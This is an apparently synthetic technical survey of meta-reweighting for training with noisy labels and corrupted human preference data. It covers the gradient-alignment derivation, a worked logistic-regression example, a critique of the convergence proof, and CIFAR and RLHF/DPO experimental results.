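# Learning to Reweight Training Examples under Label Noise and Corrupted Preference Data

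## Noisy labels, corrupted preferences and weighted training

Meta-reweighting trains machine-learning models on data that contain errors. Ordinary training gives every example equal weight, whereas meta-reweighting learns a weight for each example using a small, trusted *clean set*. An example's weight goes up if training on it lowers the model's error on the clean set, and goes down, possibly to zero, if training on it raises that error. The method comes from image classification, where cheap labels from crowdworkers or web searches are often wrong. Researchers have since applied it to human preference data, which record which of two answers a person liked better. Developers use these data to align language models with what people want.

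### What can go wrong in the data

A labelled training set pairs inputs with labels, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them. *Label noise* means that some of the labels are wrong. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) studies two of the patterns these errors can follow. Under uniform flips, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, so a mislabelled cat is as likely to be labelled "ship" as "dog". Under background flips, all wrong labels belong to one class. This happens when annotators miss objects in images, so a pedestrian nobody marked stays in the data as "background".

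The probability of a label error can also depend on the input. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines $\rho(x)$ as the probability that the label of input $x$ differs from the true one. For example, a blurred photograph of a husky is far more likely to be mislabeled, perhaps as "wolf", than a sharp photograph of a school bus.

A *malformed example* has content so damaged that no label would make it useful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes one in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The chatbot had repeated the user's prompt word for word, and the same annotator rated this echo 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. Some datasets screen for such cases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) let annotators mark a pair "Neither response is valid" and removed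 every sample that received even one such mark.

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. The pair is corrupted when the label marks the worse response as better, and the *flip rate* is the share of pairs with reversed labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. A user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the label marks the reply "That's a tough one" as better than a paragraph of usable advice.

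Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that preference data has no counterpart to flips that favour one class over another, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. The chance of a flip can still depend on the input. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, expect more flips where the responses are long, because long texts tire annotators.

### Why large networks memorise wrong labels

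Training a network means choosing its parameters $\theta$ so that a loss becomes small. Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$, which is near zero when the model gives the recorded label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one. Ordinary training minimises the average over all $N$ examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\theta).$$

Wrong labels count the same as right ones in this sum. Pan and colleagues show this by splitting the expected loss at an input $x$ into $(1-\rho(x))$ times the loss against the true label plus $\rho(x)$ times the loss against wrong labels. Lowering the total therefore involves fitting some of the wrong labels, which dominate where $\rho(x)$ is high.

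Large networks, unlike small models, have enough capacity to memorise every wrong label. Ren and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Zhang and colleagues that a standard convolutional network can fit its training labels no matter what proportion of them is flipped, and then generalises poorly. Networks first learn patterns that hold across many examples and only later fit the exceptions, so they tend to fit wrong labels late in training. Xu and colleagues base their training schedule on this order of learning.

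The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, helps to explain the order. Each example raises the model's score for its recorded label, with a gradient equal in size to one minus the probability the model already gives that label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 for a correctly labelled cat, the gradient is 0.02. For a cat mislabelled "ship", to which the model gives 0.01, the gradient is 0.99, about fifty times as large. Once the model has fitted most of the data, a minority of wrong labels can therefore account for most of the remaining gradient.

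Label noise can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, Ren and colleagues trained a 32-layer network that reached 92.5% test accuracy with correct labels but 59.5% with 40% background flips. Stopping the training early, before the network had fitted the errors, recovered only about five percentage points.

### Weighted training and two opposite rules

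The obvious remedy is to let suspicious examples count for less. Give example $i$ a weight $w_i\ge 0$ and replace the average by a weighted loss, in which each example counts in proportion to its weight:

$$L_w(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, f_i(\theta).$$

Training then looks for the parameters that make $L_w$ smallest; call them $\theta^*(w)$, since they depend on the weights.

Equal weights give ordinary training, and a weight of zero removes the example. For a long time, researchers computed the weights from the training loss by a fixed rule. In *Meta-Weight-Net*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) sort these rules into two families that contradict each other.

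Methods for handling label noise give less weight to examples with higher loss, because a label to which the model assigns very low probability may be wrong. Self-paced learning, for example, starts with the examples that are easy for the model. Methods for handling rare classes give more weight to examples with higher loss, because a model that has seen few examples of a class fits them badly and needs to learn more from them. AdaBoost, hard negative mining and focal loss all give high-loss examples more weight.

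Each rule relies on a different assumption about the data, and real data can violate both. For example, a driving dataset might contain many cars and vans but very few ambulances. One photograph shows a correctly labelled ambulance, and another shows a van mislabelled "ambulance". Early in training the model may give "ambulance" a probability of 0.05 in both cases, so both have a loss of $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. A rule based only on the loss must treat them alike, so it will either discard the rare ambulance or give more weight to the mislabelled van.

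Preference data pose a related problem even without rare classes. Liang and colleagues flipped labels in a summarisation dataset and trained a language model on it with DPO (explained below). The losses of flipped and unflipped pairs overlapped heavily, and the gap between them narrowed during training. Discarding the pairs with the largest losses would therefore have removed many unflipped ones.

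### What the clean set adds

One photograph is labelled correctly and the other is not, but the training loss does not contain that information. Ren and colleagues go further and call the problem "inherently ill-defined" until someone specifies an unbiased test set. We cannot tell from the training data alone whether a model should favour common cases or treat all classes equally, or whether an odd label is an error or a rare but correct case, because those data are themselves in doubt.

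A clean set of $M$ trusted examples, with $M$ much smaller than $N$, settles both, because its labels are correct and its mix of cases matches what the model will face. Weights are good if they produce a model with a low loss on the clean set. The correctly labelled ambulance and the mislabelled van have equal losses, but training on the ambulance should help the model recognise the ambulances in the clean set, while training on the van should hurt.

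In symbols, with $f^{v}_j$ for the loss on clean example $j$:

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f^{v}_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big),\qquad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\theta} L_w(\theta).$$

This is *bilevel optimisation*, one minimisation nested inside another. The inner problem trains the model with given weights, and the outer problem chooses the weights to minimise an objective that depends on the trained model. The weights must satisfy $w\ge 0$ because a negative weight would reward the model for getting an example wrong, which tends to make training unstable.

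Solving the problem exactly takes a great deal of compute, because each candidate set of weights requires a complete training run. Practical methods, beginning with the algorithm Ren and colleagues published in 2018, replace the inner run with a single trial update. Even an exact solution would pass any error or bias in the clean set into the weights, because that set defines what counts as good.

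The parts of this idea appeared before they were combined. Importance sampling, from 1950s statistics, weights samples from one distribution to represent another, which works when the difference between the two is known. Self-paced learning, from 2010, optimised the weights along with the model, alternating between fitting the model and choosing which easy examples to include. Data hyper-cleaning then gave every training example its own weight, treated the weights as hyperparameters (settings that training itself does not adjust) and tuned them by following the gradient of the held-out loss back through the training run. The result is nearly the bilevel problem described above. MentorNet, from 2017, trained a separate recurrent network to compute an example's weight from the history of its losses.

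### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

For language models there is often no single correct answer to use as a label. Developers therefore collect preference pairs. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The standard link between such choices and a numerical measure of quality is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between the scores:

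$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Choices in this model are random by design. If people prefer response A to B 60% of the time, 40% of honest labels will favour B, and whether those labels count as noise depends on how noise is defined.

A *reward model* is a network $r_\phi$ that learns the scores from a set $\mathcal D$ of pairs, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible:

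$$L_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model $\pi_\theta$ then trains to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for diverging from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually an earlier version of $\pi_\theta$.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The ideal solution of the penalised problem is known: it multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Turning this around expresses the score through the language model itself, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference. With $s_\theta(y)$ for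 the remaining part, the one with the logarithm, the reward-model loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the *implicit reward difference*, which measures how strongly the model prefers one response to the other, relative to the reference model. If it is 2, the pair has a loss of 0.13, but reversing the label raises the loss to 2.13. Since both training losses are averages over pairs, each pair can be given a weight $w_i$ as before.

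### How noisy preference data are

Papers on the subject often state that 20 to 40% of preference labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues repeat this range, citing, among other works, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collects earlier figures in a table. Most of the table covers labels from AI systems and reward models. Its only entry for human labels, 19 to 37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

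That paper reports that two human judges agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. Subtracting these rates from 100 gives 19 and 37, but the paper does not count wrong labels. Gao and colleagues also describe the judges as crowd workers, whereas the original paper calls them expert-level, mostly graduate students.

Much of the other evidence is similar. The table below adds *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020); *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper; *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the HH-RLHF data; *Safe RLHF* (2023); and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people judged answers to their own past questions.

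| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who produced the training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall question | 61.7% |
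| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.5% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days later | 68% |

Disagreement between annotators is a poor measure of how often they are wrong. If two annotators each err independently at rate $e$, they disagree at rate $2e(1-e)$, so 19% disagreement corresponds to about 11% wrong labels each, and 27% to about 16%. If annotators share a bias, such as preferring long answers, they agree while both are wrong, and the true error rate is higher than the disagreement suggests. Some disagreement also comes from how the question is posed. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose by five to seven points once annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately.

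When people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, they agreed with their own earlier judgments only 68% of the time, even though differences of taste between people play no part in this measure. With only 75 comparisons by 10 people, the figure could easily be off by ten points. Judgments that people had first called "much better" held up in 74% of cases, against 59% for "slightly better". Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in ratings. In PRISM, the same annotator's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. For PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they report 36%, but that count includes prompts that deserved different scores. Among prompts with the same meaning, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

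Other researchers use models to find suspicious labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that the models' average score favoured the rejected response in about a quarter of the training pairs. An outside check supports the models' ranking of labels by reliability, since GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs ranked least reliable and on 96% of the 500 ranked most reliable.

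Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, and got rates of 48% for SHP, 39% for HH-RLHF, 6% for UltraFeedback, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. A flagged label does not necessarily mean a reversed pair, because Pan and colleagues score responses singly, and a response that was better than its alternative may still look bad on its own. A rate near 50% may also mean only that the classifier could not predict the labels. Estimates for HH-RLHF range from 25% to 39% depending on the method, and rates vary so much between datasets that a single rate for "preference data" has little meaning.

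Preference labels are rarely checked against a known truth. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) includes such a check for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. Human preferences contradicted the task's true reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. Random guessing would contradict it in about 50% of cases, so the annotators were probably judging something other than what the reward measures.

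Reducing label noise costs money because it takes extra annotations. *HelpSteer2* (2024) had up to five annotators rate each sample and kept the ratings of the three who agreed most. The researchers and their vendor discarded about half of all annotations to obtain 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each. Selecting annotators who agree automatically raises measured agreement, so high agreement does not prove that the remaining labels are correct. Majority voting helps modestly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

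### What the noise costs

Gao and colleagues measured how corrupted labels harm preference training in a controlled setting. They labeled pairs of summaries and chat responses with a large reward model, which they treated as ground truth. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the result with DPO. They reported the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the answer the model gave before preference training.

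Later papers, including those by Liang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, cite the finding that a ten-point increase in noise can lower win rate by thirty points. This holds only at noise rates above 40%, where the drop was 20 to 30 points. Below 30%, a ten-point increase reduced win rate by less than ten points. Training was still a net benefit at 45% noise but was harmful at 50%.

Larger models behave similarly at moderate noise rates. Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. Win rates fell by 4 to 22 points, with the largest drop, from 56.8% to 35.2%, for Llama-2-7B on summarisation. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports only moderate losses for a reward model when half of its training labels were arbitrary. Arbitrary labels are a milder corruption than reversed ones, because a random label in a two-way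 choice is still right half the time. Randomising half the labels therefore flips a quarter of them.

In these experiments, as in *PLC-DPO* (2026), researchers treat the published labels as correct and swap the preferred and rejected responses with a fixed probability, which goes up to 30% in that paper. This matters for all later results because the artificial flips come on top of any errors already in the data. If a quarter of the pairs are mislabeled to begin with, flipping 40% at random leaves 45% mislabeled, close to the range where Gao and colleagues saw performance collapse.

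Random flips are also the least damaging kind of error, because at flip rates below 50% the correct label is still the more common one on average for every type of input. Human inconsistency can bias labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Collecting more labels from the same people would not average out such a bias, and a clean set built from their judgments would contain it too.

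## Weighting each example by how well its gradient agrees with clean data

Ren and colleagues make the bilevel problem computationally feasible by choosing new weights at every training step, using only the current batch and a few clean examples.

### One training step

Ordinary training repeats a simple update. The program draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient of their average loss, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. Meta-reweighting adds some computation between drawing the batch and moving the parameters. Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters at step $t$ and $\alpha$ for the step size. One step then goes as follows:

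1. Draw $n$ examples from the noisy training set and $m$ from the clean set.
2. Give each training example in the batch a provisional weight $\epsilon_i$, and set all of these to zero.
3. Make a lookahead step, a trial update that depends on the provisional weights: $\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\theta_t-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\nabla f_i(\theta_t)$.
4. Compute the average clean loss at $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ and differentiate it with respect to each $\epsilon_i$.
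5. Reverse the sign of each derivative and replace negative results with zero.
6. Divide by the sum, so that the weights $w_i$ add up to one. If they are all zero, leave them at zero.
7. Discard the trial parameters, return to $\theta_t$ and update the model on the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i f_i$.

The next step uses only the derivative of the clean loss with respect to each weight $\epsilon_i$, which measures how the loss would start to change if that weight rose slightly above zero. The lookahead step is therefore useful even though the trial parameters equal the current ones when every $\epsilon_i$ is zero.

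Each weight is used for only one step. When the same photograph appears in a later batch, the program computes a new weight from the model's new parameters. Shu and colleagues found that these weights fluctuate a good deal during training. Dividing by the sum also makes each weight depend on the rest of the batch, so a correctly labelled photograph gets a larger weight when most of the other photographs have wrong labels. Ren and colleagues normalise the weights because otherwise their total would change the effective step size from batch to batch.

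### Why the weight is a dot product

The chain rule turns the derivative in step 4 into something simpler. The clean loss depends on $\epsilon_i$ only through the trial parameters, and these change at the rate $-\alpha\nabla f_i(\theta_t)$ as $\epsilon_i$ grows. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\epsilon_i}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}f^v_j\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\alpha\,\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla f^v_j(\theta_t)\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla f_i(\theta_t).$$

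Let $g_i$ be the gradient of training example $i$ and $\bar g^{v}$ the average clean gradient. After the sign change and clipping, the unnormalised weight is $\alpha\max(\bar g^{v\top}g_i,\,0)$. Since $\alpha$ is the same for every example, it cancels when the weights are normalised. The relative weights therefore depend only on the *gradient alignment* $\bar g^{v\top}g_i$, the dot product of the example's gradient with the average clean gradient. It is positive when the two gradients would move the parameters in similar directions and negative when they would move them in opposing directions.

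This formula is exact because the derivative is taken at $\epsilon=0$, but the algorithm uses it approximately. The algorithm accounts for only the next training step, and it scores each example as if it were the only one in the batch. Two near-identical photographs therefore both get a high weight, even if the second adds little once the model has learned from the first.

Ren and colleagues compute the derivatives by automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to a whole program. The method uses no information about the curvature of the loss, even though the software differentiates through the lookahead step, which itself contains a gradient. Computing each $g_i$ separately and taking its dot product with $\bar g^{v}$ would give the same weights. Automatic differentiation avoids storing $n$ separate gradients, each as large as the model, but training still takes about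 three times as long as usual.

In a fully connected network the dot product splits into one term per layer. For training example $i$ and clean example $j$,

$$\nabla f^{v\top}_j\nabla f_i=\sum_{l}\big(h^{v\top}_{j,l}\,h_{i,l}\big)\big(\delta^{v\top}_{j,l}\,\delta_{i,l}\big),$$

where $h_{i,l}$ is the input to layer $l$ and $\delta_{i,l}$ is the error signal there, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output before its non-linear function. The first factor measures how similar the two examples look to the network, and the second measures whether they call for the same correction. Two examples that look alike and need opposite corrections give a large negative term.

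This exposes a wrong label, as can be seen at the last layer. With cross-entropy loss, the error signal there is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the recorded label. Suppose there are ten classes and the model still gives each a probability of 0.1. The error signals of two examples have a dot product of 0.9 if their labels match and −0.1 if they differ. If a training example looked equally similar to one clean example from every class, their contributions to the alignment would cancel, since $0.9-9\times0.1=0$. The alignment is positive only if the example looks more like the clean examples that share its label than like the others. A van mislabelled "ambulance" looks more like the clean vans, so its alignment is negative.

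Measurements on a real network agree with this account. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) recorded the derivatives of the clean loss during training on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label flips. They set the weights with an approximation of the method that needs less computation. The derivatives pointed towards a higher weight for most correctly labelled images and a lower weight for most mislabelled ones.

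When an example's alignment is negative, a weight of zero is safer than a negative weight because it wastes the example at worst. A negative weight makes training unstable because it trains the model to raise the cross-entropy loss on that example. As the model's probability for the label approaches zero, this loss grows without bound and its gradient approaches its maximum size instead of fading, so training never reaches a stopping point.

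Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) object in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* that weighting and discarding make too little use of mislabelled images, since the image itself is still good. They use the clean set to train a small network that replaces suspicious labels with better ones.

### A worked example

As an example, logistic regression with a single parameter $\theta$ gives the label $+1$ probability $\sigma(\theta x)$. The loss on a point $(x,y)$ is $\log(1+e^{-y\theta x})$, and at $\theta=0$ its gradient is $-yx/2$. The clean set is the single point $(1,+1)$, with gradient $-0.5$. The training batch has four points, one with a flipped label.

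| Training point | Gradient | Alignment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,+1)$ | −1 | 0.5 | 0.571 |
| $(1,-1)$, flipped | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| $(0.5,+1)$ | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| $(-1,-1)$ | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.286 |

Each alignment is the point's gradient times −0.5. Dividing each positive alignment by their sum, 0.875, gives the weights. The weighted gradient is −0.75, and the plain average of all four gradients is −0.3125. With a step size of 1, the weighted gradient moves $\theta$ to 0.75 and lowers the loss on the clean point from 0.693 to 0.387. The plain average would move $\theta$ to 0.3125 and lower the loss to 0.549.

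Removing the flipped point accounts for only part of the difference. The plain average of the three correct points is −0.583, and the rest of the change, from −0.583 to −0.75, comes from giving more weight to points with large gradients. The points $(2,+1)$ and $(0.5,+1)$ both have correct labels, but the first gets four times the weight of the second because its gradient is four times as long. The update multiplies each gradient by its weight, so the first point moves the model sixteen times as far as the second.

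Dividing each alignment by the lengths of the two gradients removes this preference. The result is the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction and would give the three correct points in the example equal weight. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures for choosing language models' practice problems, with half of the training rewards replaced by random ones. Cosine similarity separated good problems from corrupted ones better and led to a more accurate model. This result may not carry over to image classification, because the training procedure in *GradAlign* already rescales gradients, which makes their length less informative.

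### What the convergence proof covers

Let $G(\theta)$ be the average loss on the whole clean set. Ren and colleagues prove that the algorithm lowers $G$ under these assumptions:

- The gradient of $G$ changes at a limited rate: $\|\nabla G(\theta)-\nabla G(\theta')\|\le L\|\theta-\theta'\|$ for some constant $L$.
- No training example has a gradient longer than some constant $B$.
- Every step uses the whole clean set, which is also part of the training set.
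- The step size is small enough.

Then $G$ never rises, whatever batches come up, and in $T$ steps the gradient of $G$ becomes small in the sense that

$$\min_{0<t<T}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla G(\theta_t)\|^2\big]\le\frac{C}{\sqrt T}$$

for a constant $C$. Bringing this quantity below a target $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, the same rate that Ren and colleagues give for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

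To sketch the proof, let $a_i=\nabla G^\top g_i$ be the alignment of example $i$, and let the update be $-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\max(a_i,0)\,g_i$. To first order, $G$ changes by $-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\max(a_i,0)^2$, which is never positive. Curvature can offset this decrease, but not when the step is small enough.

The paper's limit on the step size, $\alpha\le 2n/(LB^2)$, is too large. The proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of $n$ vectors is at most the sum of their squared lengths, but for $n$ identical vectors it is $n$ times that sum. With the missing factor of $n$ restored, the conclusion still holds for $\alpha\le 2/(LB^2)$.

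The clean set has to be part of the training set because the algorithm can update the model only along the gradients of training examples. If none of these gradients had a positive alignment with the clean gradient $\nabla G$, all weights would be zero and training would stall. Including the clean examples prevents this because their gradients average to $\nabla G$, so at least one of them has a positive alignment with it unless $\nabla G$ is zero.

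The theorem describes a slightly different algorithm from the one in the experiments. It uses unnormalised weights, which shrink along with the clean gradient, while the experiments normalise the weights so that they always add up to one. The experiments also used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and the proof does not cover this.

A more basic limit is that the theorem covers only the loss on the clean set and guarantees nothing about test accuracy. A large network can fit a hundred clean images perfectly while also memorising every wrong label in the training set. The gradient of $G$ is then close to zero, which satisfies the theorem, but the model performs poorly on new data. Zhang and colleagues write that such guarantees "alone do not preclude overfitting to noisy labels", and they show that the method can no longer separate good labels from bad once the clean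 loss is close to zero.

### The CIFAR experiments

Ren and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes. They flipped 40% of the labels in two ways. For uniform flips, they trained a wide 28-layer network and used 1,000 clean images. For background flips, they trained a 32-layer network and used ten clean images per class. They averaged each result over five random draws of the flipped labels.

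Newer methods have surpassed these accuracies. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports 96.0% on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels flipped uniformly, slightly above the 95.5% that Ren and colleagues' wide network reached with correct labels. The comparisons within the original experiment are still informative, though.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. Fine-tuning means continuing to train on the clean images alone, so the fine-tuned models use the same clean data as meta-reweighting.

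| Training method | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.97 | 50.66 | 59.54 | 37.82 |
| Random weights | 86.06 | 58.01 | 69.51 | 36.56 |
| Clean images only | 46.64 | 9.94 | 15.90 | 8.06 |
| Plain training, then fine-tuning | 78.66 | 54.52 | 82.82 | 54.23 |
| Early stopping, then fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | 85.19 | 55.22 |
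| Random weights, then fine-tuning | 86.55 | 58.54 | not reported | not reported |
| Meta-reweighting | 86.92 | 61.34 | 86.73 | 59.30 |

Meta-reweighting did best in every column. It also did far better than training on the clean images alone, so it must learn mostly from the noisy data. The clean images seem to do little more than guide training, since cutting them to 15 in total lowered the score by only about two points with background flips on CIFAR-10.

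Halfway through training, Ren and colleagues gave the model a batch of images it had never seen, some with background-flipped labels. As intended, most of the mislabelled images got a weight of zero. A model trained without reweighting quickly lost accuracy on held-out data after the first cut in the step size, while the reweighted model kept its accuracy until the end of training.

Reweighting beats plain training by much more than it beats simpler uses of the same clean images. With background flips, stopping early and then fine-tuning on the clean images came within 1.5 points of reweighting on CIFAR-10 and about 4 points on CIFAR-100.

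Meta-reweighting also lowers accuracy when the labels are correct. Ren and colleagues call the drop at zero noise slight and attribute it to the clean set, a small sample with its own quirks. In later tests by Shu and colleagues, the same wide network reached 92.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with meta-reweighting and 95.60% without it, and the gap on CIFAR-100 was seven points.

### Why random weights did almost as well

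The most surprising result in the table is that random weights, which contain no information about the labels, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uniform flips from 67.97% to 86.06%, about 95% of the gain from meta-reweighting. To make these weights, Ren and colleagues drew a number $z_i$ from a standard normal distribution for each example, replaced negative numbers with zero and divided by the sum. With fine-tuning added, random weights reached 86.55%, which is within the margin of error of meta-reweighting's 86.92%.

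Ren and colleagues suggest a two-part explanation. Random weights act as a strong regulariser, making it harder for the model to memorise individual examples, and the training objective still favours the right answer under uniform flips. About half of each batch gets zero weight and the rest is weighted unevenly, so updates from a batch of 100 vary about as much as those from an ordinary batch of 32, which is consistent with the first part. Meta-reweighting also sets many weights to zero and leaves the others uneven, so some of its gain may come from regularisation too.

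The second part follows from a formula in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). Let $p_k$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class $k$, and let a share $\rho$ of labels flip uniformly among $c$ classes. The recorded label is then $k$ with probability

$$\tilde p_k=\Big(1-\frac{c\rho}{c-1}\Big)p_k+\frac{\rho}{c-1}.$$

With ten classes and $\rho=0.4$ this is $0.556\,p_k+0.044$. The probabilities move closer together but keep their order, so the most probable label is still the true one. This holds for any flip rate below $(c-1)/c$, which is 90% for CIFAR-10. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, even without correcting for the noise.

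With uniform flips, the damage comes from memorisation, and anything that slows memorisation will help. When Lin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform flips, plain training peaked at 87.93% accuracy and ended at 71.30%. The peak is higher than the 86.92% that Ren and colleagues reported for meta-reweighting, although the network and training schedule were different. A developer would still need some trusted labels to know when to stop training.

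Background flips distort the objective itself. If 40% of the labels in every other class become "background", the recorded label is a given non-background class $k$ with probability $0.6\,p_k$ and "background" with probability $0.4+0.6\,p_b$, where $p_k$ and $p_b$ are the true probabilities of class $k$ and background. Class $k$ is then more likely than "background" only if $p_k-p_b$ exceeds two thirds. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would label an image "background" even if the true probabilities were 70% cat and 10% background.

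No amount of regularisation corrects this, because the model would be learning the labels exactly as given. So random weights achieved a little over a third of meta-reweighting's gain on CIFAR-10 with background flips. On CIFAR-100 they did slightly worse than plain training, but that figure is doubtful because the paper reports the same accuracy and margin of error for another baseline, and one of the two may be a copying mistake.

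Uniform label flips mostly test whether a method delays memorisation. Testing whether the weights identify wrong labels requires noise that favours particular classes or depends on the image. Results from Lin and colleagues support this distinction. With 40% uniform flips, their label-correction method ended only 0.8 points above the peak of plain training, but it ended 8.4 points above the peak when the chance of a flip depended on the image.

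*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) similarly reports that Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two other popular methods for noisy labels, fail in ways that depend on how the noise arises, even at comparable noise rates.

By this standard, the evidence for the method of Ren and colleagues is good but incomplete. Shu and colleagues tested it on labels flipped into two fixed classes, using 1,000 clean images. At a 40% flip rate, it reached 85.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.77% for plain training and 74.07% for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 it reached 50.98%, compared with 43.01% and 46.37%. But focal loss, which uses no clean data and was not designed for noisy labels, reached 54.13% on CIFAR-100. Neither group reports results for random weights followed by fine-tuning on this kind of noise, which would show most directly how much the alignments contribute.

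### Later tests

Rare classes also test the mechanism, because random weights do not favour them. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines, with up to 200 nines for each four and only ten clean images. With meta-reweighting, the error rate rose by only about two percentage points even at 200 to 1, while random weights did about as well as plain training.

Patil, Boardley and colleagues (2024), in *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, repeated this part of the work with their own code. They first trained a small network on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class made up between 50% and 90% of the images. Meta-reweighting beat plain training at every level of imbalance, and the margin grew as the imbalance increased.

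They then fine-tuned a larger network on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions from seven diagnostic classes, with three clean images per class. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. Meta-reweighting reached 65.56%, compared with 16.69% for a sampler that draws rare classes more often and 14.07% for plain training.

The margin is so large because the baselines failed. Guessing at random among seven classes gives 14.3%. With plain training, the model recognised only 7% of ordinary moles, which make up about two thirds of the dataset. Plain training on unbalanced data normally does best on the most common class, so something other than class imbalance must have gone wrong. The better comparison is with a public competition on the same task, in which the ten best entries scored between 78% and 88%. Patil and colleagues did not test label noise, so their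 results neither confirm nor contradict the CIFAR findings.

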